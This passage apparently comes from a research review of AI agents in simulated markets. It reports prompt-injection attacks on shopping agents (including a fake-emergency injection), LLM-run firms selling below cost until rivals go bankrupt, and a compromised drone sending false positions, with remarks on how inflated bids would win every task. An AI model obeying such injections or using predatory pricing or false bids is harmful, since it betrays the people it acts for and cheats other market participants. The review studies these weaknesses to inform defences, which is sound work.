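In Diagon, the buyer also evaluates the work, so it gains by finding fault. The only deterrent is that agents that might work for it can see its payment history. The 50% minimum payment protects workers from unfair buyers, but it also guarantees them half the price for worthless work. In a single run, telling the agents to be honest led to more disputes because honest buyers marked down poor work. Liu and colleagues did not train the workers to please the buyers, so Diagon is better evidence that evaluation is hard than that agents exploit it.

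### Influencing the buyer

Sellers can also manipulate the buyer before the sale. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an offer. A customer wants specific items and amenities, such as parking, at the lowest price.

To test manipulation, they changed the descriptions of some businesses. Some changes copied ordinary marketing tricks, such as false awards, invented reviews and warnings about rivals. Others were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. One injection announced a fake emergency and told customers' agents not to contact the other restaurants.

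Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the fake emergency. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence of the range of weaknesses than of how current models behave.

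The order in which offers arrived mattered more than any manipulation. Customers' agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10- to 30-fold, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). The order of search results had much less effect, except on Qwen3-4B, which favoured the third business listed.

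The harm to customers from accepting the first offer depends on how often a later offer would have been better. The bias toward first offers probably explains part of the fall in total customer welfare when agents received 100 search results instead of three, which was 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. A seller can exploit the bias by answering faster. A program that collects sealed bids until a deadline and compares them together would remove this advantage but add some delay.

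### Selling below cost

A seller can also charge less than its costs until its rivals go bankrupt, then raise its price. In Karten and colleagues' other market, "The Crash", five firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three firms. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of firms went bankrupt and the final price was 3.4 times cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt and the final price was 3.7 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt and the final price was 1.9 times cost.

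There is no evidence that the firms planned this, but an owner with enough outside money could do it deliberately. A market that removes agents when they run out of wealth is especially vulnerable. The designer would see asks below cost, then agents leaving and prices rising.

Telling firms never to sell below cost helped when each customer saw only one price. When customers saw all five firms' prices, more than 65% of firms failed even though all five had that instruction, so selling below cost may not fully explain the failures. The platform could enforce a minimum price, but it would need to know each agent's costs, and too high a minimum would keep out agents that really are cheaper.

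### A compromised member of the team

Agents that share an owner have few reasons to cheat, but an outsider can still take over one of them. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four drones defending an area against two or four intruders. Each drone set its bids with help from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the drones divided the tasks by consensus auction. With honest reports, intruders got past the auction team in 15% of games, compared with 32% for a team commanded by one model. When one drone reported false positions, the intruders' success rate rose by 12 percentage points against the commanded team and changed by at most 5 against the auction team.

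The compromised drone lied about positions, but lying about its bids would be a harder test. Consensus auctions have no payments, so a false bid carries no penalty. A drone that announced a bid of 1,000 for every task would win them all and could leave them undone. The other drones could ignore any bid above a task's maximum reward, but a false bid just below that limit would still win.
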